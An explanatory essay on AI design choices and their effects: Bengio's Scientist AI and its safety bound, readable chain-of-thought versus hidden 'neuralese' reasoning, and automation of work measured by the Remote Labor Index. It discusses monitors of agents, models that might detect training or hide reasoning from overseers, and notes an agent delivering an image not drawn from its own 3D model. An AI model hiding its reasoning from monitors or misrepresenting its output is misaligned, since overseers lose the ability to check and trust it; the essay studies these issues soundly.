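Even a tool that never acts might have picked up unwanted goals if it learned its skills by pursuing rewards. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to prevent this by changing the training. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed three uses for their design, which they call Scientist AI: helping scientists with research, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build more intelligent systems safely. That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI.

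*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail, starting with the training data. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "the Earth is flat" learns to produce such sentences. The Scientist AI would instead receive a record that a certain author wrote this on a certain date. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would count as facts. Someone's written plea not to die would then be evidence about that person, not an example for the model to follow.

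The Predictor, the system's core, learns from these records to estimate how probable any statement is. It treats "the Earth is flat" as a hypothesis and evaluates how well that hypothesis explains all the data, including why some people believe it. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a perfect reasoner would assign given its starting assumptions and all the data. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor then estimates how likely each of these is and averages over them.

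Bengio and colleagues require that training never favor one version of the Predictor over another because of what its predictions would cause after release. They call this consequence invariance. It addresses Gwern's concern that even a system that only answers questions, if rewarded for accurate forecasts, could improve its score by making the world simpler. For example, it could cause a bank's collapse by announcing it. The Scientist AI would gain nothing from this because it trains on a fixed set of data. Its makers may add later events to the data for a future version, but may not choose between versions by how accurate their forecasts were after release.

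That rule may be hard for a business to follow. If LawZero sold several versions of a product and kept the one customers liked best, it would be selecting predictors by their consequences, and it might end up with one that makes flattering or frightening predictions.

Separate software, whose rules people can inspect, would decide what to do with the predictions. Before releasing an answer or letting an agent act, it would use the Predictor to estimate how much this would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with doing nothing. It would block anything that raised them too much. The limit applies to the relative increase, so if it were a doubling of the odds, the software would block an action that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, but allow one that raised it from 10% to 15%. A hundred actions that each raised the odds by 10% would also pass, though together they could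 multiply the odds by nearly 14,000. Bengio and colleagues say that a real system would therefore need a limit on the total as well.

### What the safety proof covers

The 2026 paper also contains a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an accepted amount even with the safety checks in place. The argument sorts all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, a measure of how far they are from the ideal posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. The bound is then

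P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If one in a billion Predictors in the worst band were dangerous, and training could make the dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but the hard part is showing that *R* and *C* are small. For *C*, Bengio and colleagues argue that training which ignores consequences does not favor the dangerous Predictors. For *R*, they argue that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They give the example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 people. The Predictor would have to wrongly approve about 100 replies to each person, or 10,000 in all. If it made each mistake independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

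Mistakes in a neural network are rarely independent, though. If a Predictor had learned that a certain manipulative tone is harmless, that one error could lead it to approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of the Predictors in a band had this flaw, the relevant probability would be 1%, which is larger by a factor of about 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁸. Bengio and colleagues say that their number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the argument for a tiny *R* is much weaker. Experiments could show that *R* is too large by finding dangerous Predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

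The bound also leaves out several ways such a system could do harm. People could misuse an honest Predictor, or it could make a mistake because it had too little data. Somebody also has to specify which harms to avoid, and the bound doesn't cover any they forget. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also say they have listed only what the conversion of the training data must achieve and have not yet supplied a complete method.

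"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (2025) claims that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, whereas agents seem to become more prone to deception. The argument is that the Scientist AI's training objective has a single best solution, the honest posterior, and more computing power brings the system closer to it. But this makes the system safer only if the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the dangers, because more computing power can't make up for missing evidence.

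### LawZero's money and progress

Nobody can yet say how much performance the design would lose, because LawZero has published no comparison between a full Scientist AI and a leading model. There are reasons to expect some loss. The design forbids rewarding the Predictor for producing good outcomes in the world, and developers use such rewards to train agents to do long tasks. Averaging over many explanations and checking every action an agent proposes also take extra computing power. But better-calibrated predictions would be valuable in science and medicine, where a confident mistake can be harmful.

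LawZero's list of research includes experiments on existing models. In one, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (their adjustable numbers) could often identify which sentence they were processing when researchers disturbed their internal activity. This matters for safety because a model might use such signals to detect that it is in training, but the experiment didn't test the Scientist AI. The 2026 paper left most of the empirical work for later.

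LawZero was short of money at first but is much less so now. It had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In July 2026 it had about 40 employees and had not yet decided what its eventual product would be (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources. In September, the Canadian and German governments promised up to C$300 million, though the final amount may be lower (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

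Canada had reasons besides safety for its investment. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". A government that worries about depending on American companies has a reason to want a different design, apart from any gain in safety.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's favorable article *How to keep AI in check?* The first would be a guardrail that watches agents such as Anthropic's Claude and blocks actions that look too dangerous. *AI Safety* (2026) also describes the Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system, in which an agent might propose installing a software patch and the Predictor would forecast the consequences. This role is more modest than the one Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, when they hoped to offer an alternative to building agents at all. A good guardrail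 could make agents easier to sell and so strengthen the dominant design. However, LawZero's managers say they might eventually build a complete model to compete with ChatGPT and Claude.

The Scientist AI is therefore one of the untested designs. It hasn't failed on merit, and for most of its short history the project had too little money for a large trial. The new funding should pay for a serious test of the guardrail, but probably not for a fair contest with the leading general models, whose developers have far larger budgets. Investors valued OpenAI at US$852 billion in March 2026.

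### Reasoning in words or in numbers

In the dispute over readable reasoning, the established design is the one with the claimed safety advantage. A standard language model uses a fixed number of layers of calculation for each fragment of text it writes. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this depth limits how far a model can think in one go, and that even the best models can't solve a complex problem that way. They write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, points out that most leading models write these notes, called a chain of thought, in English.

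The notes help developers learn why a model did something, and perhaps notice a bad intention before it leads to harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a large group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a new and fragile opportunity for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They asked developers to measure and report how much people can learn from their models' reasoning, and to consider this in design decisions.

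Developers originally had models write out their reasoning because this made them better at hard problems, and the safety benefit was a side effect. That benefit could be lost if another way of reasoning turns out to work better, because developers would no longer have a performance reason to keep using written reasoning.

The main alternative is for the model to feed its internal state, a long list of numbers, back into itself without first turning it into words. Researchers call this "neuralese". Langtree (2026) gives the usual argument for it in *Neuralese Recurrence*, that a list of numbers can hold much more information than a word. If a model chooses among 131,072 fragments of text, each choice conveys at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. An internal state of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 160,000 bits, more than 9,000 times as much. The real advantage must be far smaller,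 since a model can't make good use of every bit and can write many words, but writing plainly loses some information.

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained GPT-2, a small and by then old model, to reason in internal states. It solved 34% of grade-school math problems, compared with 43% with written reasoning, but used about a third as many steps. It solved 97% of logic puzzles that required searching through many possible paths, compared with 78% with written reasoning, possibly because an internal state can keep several paths open at once, while a written sentence commits the model to one. These results are a good reason to take the efficiency argument seriously, though a model as small as GPT-2 can't show how large the gain would be in frontier models.

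A middle option is to let the model calculate for longer between words. With "recurrent depth", the model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing each word. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 calculations in sequence and a model can do 100 before it has to write. It needs ten passes, with nine notes between them. If it runs through its layers five times per pass, it can do 500 calculations before writing, so it needs only two passes and one note. That note may be in good English, but a reader would learn much less from it than from nine about how the model reached its answer.

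On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique of this kind in its Astra model. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts an account that identifies the technique as recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak, said that if the report was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers also said Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak.

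If the report is right, OpenAI moved away from a property that its chief scientist had publicly called valuable. This didn't break a promise, because the 2025 paper made recommendations that could not bind any company. Firmer commitments are hard to find. The closest is a draft code of conduct from Microsoft's AI division, which includes the line "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it" (quoted in Baronchelli 2026, *Neuralese in plain English*). Microsoft also argues that companies should be able to monitor advanced agents before giving them more autonomy in research. The principle is clear, but it doesn't set a limit on hidden calculation, and a draft code is easy to change.

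Written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. Langtree mentions experiments in which models solved multi-step problems while writing only rows of dots, so the text showed none of the work. Leading models have also become better at solving problems without writing, which *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes as a reason to doubt the future of the approach. The same study found that developers can train models to write reasoning that tells a reader more about the models' future behavior, and that this helped even in models whose reasoning had become less informative. It is still unknown whether the improvement lasts through further training.

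Readable reasoning is thus still the usual design in late 2026, and it hasn't proved inferior. It is also well funded, since every leading developer has paid to improve models that reason in words. It is unclear how much performance a company gives up by keeping it. Versions of Astra are among the strongest public models, but they differ from their rivals in many other ways, so we can't tell from their scores how much hidden reasoning contributed. A developer could find out by training two models with the same data and computing power, requiring one to write its intermediate steps in words, and publishing the difference in performance. If the difference were only a few percent, companies would lose little by keeping readable reasoning, but if it were large, readable reasoning would probably survive only where companies agree to keep it or governments require it.

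## How far does the machine-tool history carry over to AI?

For most workers, how a model reasons matters less than whether their employer uses it for augmentation, which makes them more capable, or for automation, which does the work without them. That choice is the closest AI parallel to the contest between record-playback and numerical control (NC), because in each case the two options meet much the same need but affect skill and control very differently.

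| | Machine tools, 1950s to 1980s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for early development | The US Air Force | Technology companies and their investors |
| What counts as success | Complex, accurate aircraft parts | Matching or beating people at their own tasks |
| Whose skill goes in | One machinist's (record-playback) or a programmer's (NC) | That of millions of people who wrote text and code |
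| Who gains control | Managers in some plants, operators in others | Employers, and the companies that supply the models |
| What it costs to change course | New controllers, and toolmakers willing to build them | Little to turn an agent into an assistant, a lot to replace neural networks |

### Money and the measure of success

NC's designers had a military customer that cared more about making difficult aircraft parts than about price. Military money was once very important in AI too. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) mentions Thinking Machines, an American company whose Connection Machine was one of the few computers of the 1980s to depart from the usual general-purpose processor. The company went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran out.

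Private companies now pay for most work at the frontier of AI. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. According to Stanford University's AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of notable new models in 2024. Companies' share of computing power is probably at least as large, because their models are much bigger than universities'.

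This makes AI less like the machine-tool case, because a company selling AI must eventually find customers who will pay enough to cover its costs, whereas the Air Force's contractors could charge their machines to the government. But investors have covered years of losses at AI companies, which for a while gives developers some of the same freedom to build what they believe in before ordinary customers decide whether to buy it.

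AI developers' beliefs show in how they measure progress. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues complained that the field optimizes for "artificial metrics of human replication" when it could aim to augment human creativity and cooperation. Suppose one model can do 40% of a set of tasks alone but is no help with the rest, while another can do only 30% alone but lets people finish the rest twice as fast. A test of models working alone would rank the first model higher, although most employers would get more from the second. It is hard to say how much such tests have steered development, because a model that does well alone is usually also a better assistant. Tests without human participants are also cheaper to run, so developers have a reason to prefer them that has nothing to do with wanting to replace people.

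### Whose skill goes into the machine

Today's AI captures skill much as record-playback did. General Electric's record-playback machine copied what a skilled person had done, and a language model learns largely from what skilled people have written. But AI's effect on bargaining power is closer to that of NC. The record-playback machine would have needed a machinist again for every new part, whereas a trained model can write new programs without more help from the programmers whose code it learned from.

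In 2023, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an office equivalent of record-playback. A company gave customer-support workers an AI assistant that had learned from past conversations what the best performers tended to say. Workers with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices improved by about a third, but the most experienced workers gained very little. The assistant clearly succeeded as augmentation, but the people whose skill it had captured benefited least, and their employer now depended on them less.

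A copy of someone's finished work can also be cheap. To build the *Remote Labor Index*, a test of AI agents on real freelance projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought existing work samples from freelancers for an average of $41 each. The projects used in the test had cost an average of $633 to produce. The $41 price is only a rough guide to what recorded skill is worth, because the buyers wanted the samples for testing rather than training and the freelancers kept whatever they had earned the first time. But it suggests that individuals selling such recordings have little bargaining power.

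### Who gains control

Employees at AI companies already supervise more machine work than they can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Instead, they spend time on what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor the agents.

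Employees who supervise AI agents are in a similar position to the machinists who minded NC machines. Employers kept needing those machinists because programs contained errors. But a machinist could often see or hear a bad cut, while an error in an agent's long report may go unnoticed. An employee who is formally in charge of ten agents may therefore have less control than a machinist who could adjust the feed rate.

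Junior positions have also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and its hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment than on technical implementation. Similarly, when American metalworking adopted computer control, production jobs disappeared but average skill in the remaining jobs held up. People usually acquire judgment by doing junior work, so fewer junior jobs could mean that fewer people develop it, a problem the machine-tool studies hardly cover. Anthropic makes the agents and has reorganized itself around them, so other employers may change more slowly.

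Suppliers also have more power over AI than they had over machine tools. Once a toolmaker had sold a lathe, its owner decided who could run it and how. Most companies rent access to the leading AI models, and the supplier can change the terms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, says that the company routes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, and that customers once lost access to the earlier Fable 5. Some of these controls have good safety reasons, but they mean that a union that won Kongsberg-style rights from an employer might find that the employer didn't fully control the system.

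### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term *hardware lottery* for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s but couldn't use them at scale until the 2010s.

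Neural networks require huge numbers of simple multiplications, which a computer can do at the same time. The standard processors of the 1980s and 1990s worked through instructions largely one after another and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, suited the job much better. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

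People who bought graphics chips to play games paid for a technology that made modern AI practical, much as the US Navy paid for the first light-water reactors. Inadequate hardware delayed neural networks, but so did the lack of large collections of labeled images until about 2009. Hooker's history is good evidence that hardware affected when neural networks succeeded, but weaker evidence that some other kind of AI would have become dominant on different chips.

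Sara Hooker worries that chipmakers now design for neural networks, which makes other approaches more expensive to explore. She estimated that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialized chips. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded with chips of their own, and finding out would have cost far more than a typical research project.

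*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI. It warns that chips tuned for transformers could leave text diffusion neglected, even if it might be better in the long run. A text-diffusion model drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly instead of writing one word after another. But in 2025 the start-up Inception released such a model that ran very fast on ordinary Nvidia chips, so the hardware did not prevent this alternative from being developed. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware. It recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them.

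The hardware lottery matters less for the choice between augmentation and automation. Factories that wanted record-playback needed a different controller from those that wanted NC. The same trained model on the same chips can suggest a line of code to a programmer or do the whole task itself. Tool AI and Bengio's Scientist AI can use standard chips too. If companies find it hard to go back from agents to assistants, the obstacle will be lost skills or changed business models, not the hardware.

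### Has AI research narrowed?

Industry's money could also limit which alternatives researchers study. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, using the 1.84 million papers posted to a large public archive by August 2020. They used software to sort the AI papers by topic, then measured how varied the topics were.

One of their measures adds up the square of each topic's share of the papers, so a higher score means a more concentrated field. If four topics each had a quarter of the papers, the score would be 0.25. If one had 70% and the others 10% each, it would be 0.52. Other measures take account of how different the topics are from each other.

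On most measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from about 2017. Individual organizations generally kept broadening their research, so the stagnation may have come from many of them moving into the same topics. In random samples of 1,000 papers, work involving companies was less diverse than other work on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as recommendation systems, advertising and graphics chips, while academics did relatively more on health and on law and ethics.

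Company ownership seems to be only part of the explanation. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organizations, adjusting for how much each published, and found a statistically clear difference between companies and other organizations in only 5 of 18 versions of the test. Some of the narrowest organizations were leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford.

The figures end before ChatGPT, so they don't describe the field today. They also measure variety of topics rather than designs, so the field would look diverse even if researchers applied the same transformer to medicine, law and robotics. The data also can't distinguish a field that narrowed because one method works better from one that locked in prematurely. The leading companies have since converged on one general recipe, which suggests that designs have narrowed at the frontier, whether or not topics have.

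### Why companies may automate too much

The economist Daron Acemoglu developed a theory of *directed technical change* to explain which inventions people pay for. Inventors invest where they expect the most profit, which depends on the price an invention will fetch and the number of people who will use it. If a kind of worker is scarce and expensive, tools that save those workers' time fetch a high price. If a kind of worker is plentiful, tools for them to use have a large market. These two effects can favor different inventions, and Acemoglu showed that market size has the stronger effect if employers can fairly easily substitute one kind of worker for another.

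Developers have a strong financial reason to build AI that does whole jobs. Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year. An AI assistant that makes her 10% more productive is worth about $6,000 a year to her employer, while a system that replaces her is worth up to $60,000. This difference would draw investment toward replacement even if no manager cared about control, so Noble's explanation is less necessary for AI than it was for machine tools.

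A company can save more from automation than society gains. If a system that costs $50,000 a year replaces an employee paid $60,000, the employer gains $10,000. But if the employee's next job produces only $45,000 worth of goods a year, the economy loses $5,000. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have called automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but raises productivity only a little. Cyrus McCormick's molding machines, which made worse castings at higher cost, would be an extreme case.

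Taxes can push employers further toward machines. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the American tax system taxed labor at 25% or more and equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, an employer would save money by replacing a worker with a machine even if the machine required up to 19% more resources (1.25 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.19).

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that the direction of technology depends on the visions of powerful people, and that new machines have made most people richer only when institutions made the machines' owners share the gains. That year they and the economist David Autor proposed policies to steer AI toward helping workers. The government would tax labor and machines equally, fund research on tools that complement people, and employ experts who could judge whether such tools were worth adopting in public schools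 and health care.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson imagined that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece. People would have had plenty of clay pots and tunics without working for them, but no vaccines or airplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then came from doing new things. Brynjolfsson also warned that workers whom machines can replace lose economic and political bargaining power, and with it the means to change their situation. He thought technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all had excessive incentives to automate.

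### Can anyone tell which tools help workers?

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in 2023 that a tool which automates one person's task often augments someone else. London taxi drivers spend years memorizing the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which hurt them but let many other people earn money by driving. In customer support, an AI that imitated the best workers mostly helped novices. But computers augmented educated office workers for decades, and many economists think this increased inequality. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb concluded that policymakers should consider who gains and who loses rather than whether a developer set out to imitate people.

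This is a strong objection to funding or banning tools based on whether officials label them "augmenting". It is much weaker against taxing labor and machines equally, which doesn't require anyone to classify tools. The objection also depends on people having other tasks to move to. Navigation software created work for drivers because cars still needed drivers, but a driverless taxi would help neither the experts nor the novices. So the disagreement depends heavily on how soon AI can do whole jobs.

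### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The Remote Labor Index is the best available measure of this because it uses entire projects. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each came with a client's brief, the necessary files and the work a professional had delivered. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

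In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the 240 projects, or six. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%.

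Part of the early rise in scores came from a better setup for the agents rather than the models themselves. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized their work. Employers can use the same setup, so the improvement is still real for anyone deciding whether to hire a freelancer.

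The success rate matters mainly because it affects cost. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Suppose a client always tries the AI first for $150 and pays a freelancer the average $633 if the result isn't good enough. With a success rate of 15.8%, this costs about $683 per project, more than hiring the freelancer from the start. At 41.3% it costs about $522, a saving of roughly 18%. The client breaks even at about 24%, so on these assumptions full substitution went from losing money to saving it within months. This excludes the cost of checking the work, which can be considerable. In one case, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't come from its 3D model, and a client would have had to open the model to notice.

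These projects are easier to hand over than most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and projects that required dealing with people, and made sure every brief contained enough information to finish the work. Employees often have to work out what the task is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Both results can be right if agents are much better at well-specified projects than at the rest of a job.

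Still, the rise strengthens Mechanize's argument that full substitutes will compete, and it weakens Luke Drago's case for augmentation. Drago argued in 2025 that developers could keep people competitive "for a long time" by building tools around AI's weaknesses, but those weaknesses have shrunk quickly. He also hoped to draw away talented researchers, who were so scarce that Meta offered one of them a billion dollars and was refused. Drawing them away will have less effect if agents take over more of the research.

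The index can't show whether professionals with agents do better than agents working alone, because it doesn't include freelancers who use AI. Researchers could give both the same projects and compare cost and quality. A single result may not hold as AI improves, as happened in chess. For some years after computers beat the world champion in 1997, a person with a computer could outplay a computer alone, but a human partner now adds very little.

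### Where the analogy breaks down

Record-playback and NC were rival ways to do one trade's work, and a machinists' union could bargain over them plant by plant. AI is general-purpose. A few developers make decisions that affect accountants, programmers and illustrators at once, and these workers have no common union. But a general model also leaves more choices to its users, who can use it to assist workers in one office and replace them in another.

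Copying an AI model also costs much less than building another NC machine. Each new machine had to be built in a factory, while a developer can run another copy of a model on any suitable computer. This helps automation spread once it works, but it would help a good augmenting system just as much, so it gives neither design an advantage.

Rivalry between states is stronger in AI than it was in machine tools, although the Air Force's role in numerical control was also military. This rivalry gives governments a reason to subsidize capable AI, but much less reason to care whether a bank uses it to replace its clerks.

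AI may replace managers, and this is the difference from machine tools that most damages Noble's explanation. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as a "lead agent" that can coordinate more than a thousand other agents, which is a kind of supervision. If managers choose technology to protect their authority, they should automate the jobs below them and spare their own. If companies choose technology to cut costs, owners should replace managers too as soon as that is cheaper. The fall in the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fits both predictions, because cutting costs would also start with junior jobs if agents are best at junior work. Data on middle managers in companies that use agents heavily would better distinguish the two explanations.

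### The pace of organizational change

Even a capable substitute has no effect until organizations use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities. They use the label "technological determinism" only for the view that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks, a view they say many AI chief executives express. They want serious institutional reform and a broad set of defenses against AI's risks, centered on societal resilience.

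The slow spread of numerical control (NC) through American metalworking supports Narayanan and Kapoor on timing. *AI as Normal Technology*, their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate species of intelligent being.

AI could still spread much faster than NC did. An office can start using an agent without buying a machine or waiting for the old one to wear out. New companies can also organize around agents from the start and take customers from slower rivals. If they do, the pace depends on how easily new companies can enter a market. Entry is hard in medicine, where the law requires licenses, and easy in illustration or web design.

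Slow adoption would give workers and governments time to bargain, as the Norwegian metalworkers did from 1971. It wouldn't by itself favor AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them, because companies also have to change their habits to get much out of an AI assistant. If a company already buys finished work from freelancers, replacing them with AI may take less reorganization than teaching its own staff to work with it.

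## Does calling AI inevitable change what gets built?

Predictions about AI reach the people building it. If a lab expects its rivals to choose a faster design over a safer one, it may do the same, and the prediction then comes true partly because people believed it. Whether this can happen depends on what a lab would lose by choosing the safer design when its rivals don't.

### A race between two labs

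Two labs must each choose between a safer design and a faster one, without knowing what the other will do. If both choose the safer design, each gets a payoff of 4. If both choose the faster one, each gets 2. If only one lab chooses the faster design, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Let *p* be the probability a lab assigns to its rival choosing the safer design. The safer design is then worth 4*p* on average, and the faster one is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so the safer design is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If *p* is 80%, the lab expects 3.2 from the safer design and 2.8 from the faster one. If *p* drops to 50%, it expects 2 and 2.5, so it switches to the faster design.

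The designs are as good as they were before. If both labs lose confidence and switch to the faster design, each ends up with 2 instead of 4, and the prediction that this design was inevitable seems to have been right. Both labs will switch if each fears that the other believes the prediction, even if neither does.

If the payoff for being faster alone rises from 3 to 5, the faster design is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every value of *p*. Even a lab that is certain its rival will be safe does better by going faster, so its beliefs about the rival no longer affect its choice.

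| Chance that the other lab chooses the safer design | Value of the safer design | Value of the faster design if going faster alone pays 3 | Value of the faster design if going faster alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 67% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Game theorists call the race with a payoff of 3 an assurance game and the one with a payoff of 5 a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs stay fixed, an inevitability claim can be self-fulfilling only in the assurance game. Even there, it has to move a lab's confidence across the threshold, so a drop from 95% to 75% would not change the lab's decision.

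But claims about AI can also change what labs think the payoffs are. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in AI's power to transform society creates pressure to be first. If the payoff for going faster alone is 3.5, a lab must be more than 80% sure that its rival will choose the safer design before it does the same. At 4 or above, no amount of confidence is enough. A lab that believes the winner will dominate the world economy may therefore go faster even if it trusts its rivals to choose the safer design.

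A government can change the payoffs too. Suppose it fines any lab 1.5 for using the faster design in the prisoner's dilemma. A lab that goes faster alone now gets 3.5, and if both go faster, each gets 0.5. The safer design becomes the better choice for any lab that is more than 50% confident its rival will also choose it. A legislator who thinks nobody can stop the race has no reason to propose the fine, so a claim of inevitability could affect the outcome through the legislature even if it makes no difference to the labs.

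It is hard to tell which of the two games AI companies are playing. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared limits on superintelligence fits both, because in both games the labs do better if they are all safe than if they all go fast. A company's behavior when it is confident that its rivals are holding back would reveal more.

### What senators said about a pause

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the statements by theme and found that industry witnesses and senators often shared three beliefs: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that America's values and interests depend on its companies' success in AI.

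In the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and hardly anyone to enforce the law. Two of the three witnesses that day, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

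Leach goes too far in concluding that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. Blumenthal was predicting what companies would do without rules, and as a senator he could help write them. In September 2023, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a license from an independent body to develop the most advanced general-purpose models. The proposal made no progress in that Congress, but Blumenthal evidently thought the government could influence how companies built AI even if it couldn't get them to pause.

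It is also unclear how much the senators' views came from the industry. Cory Booker said in the first hearing that there was no way to put the AI genie back in the bottle. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, used the same image in the third. Leach coded the hearings alone, and the paper gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, ten of them from industry.

Leach makes a better point, that Sam Altman left out the option of not building the technology. Altman told the senators that OpenAI could release its technology gradually, so that institutions had time to adjust, or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. An audience comparing these two options may never ask whether OpenAI should build it at all.

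According to Leach, the industry contradicted itself by calling AI inevitable while warning that heavy regulation would make it stagnate. Witnesses could answer that AI will certainly arrive somewhere, but strict American rules would let another country get it first. That answer resolves the contradiction, but it changes the argument to one about who will control AI, which requires evidence about the state of the competition.

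### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that talk of an AI race could do harm of its own, even if nobody was racing yet. Leaders who describe AI as a contest encourage people to cut corners on safety, make it harder to cooperate with the other side, and may start the race they describe. In the two-lab game, such talk makes each lab trust the other less and value winning more, and both changes favor the faster design.

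The argument is theoretical, but the Cold War offers a partial precedent. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, American intelligence had found that the Soviets had only a handful and that the United States was well ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Fear of a missile gap helped build political support for more weapons, although the military and its suppliers had other reasons to want them.

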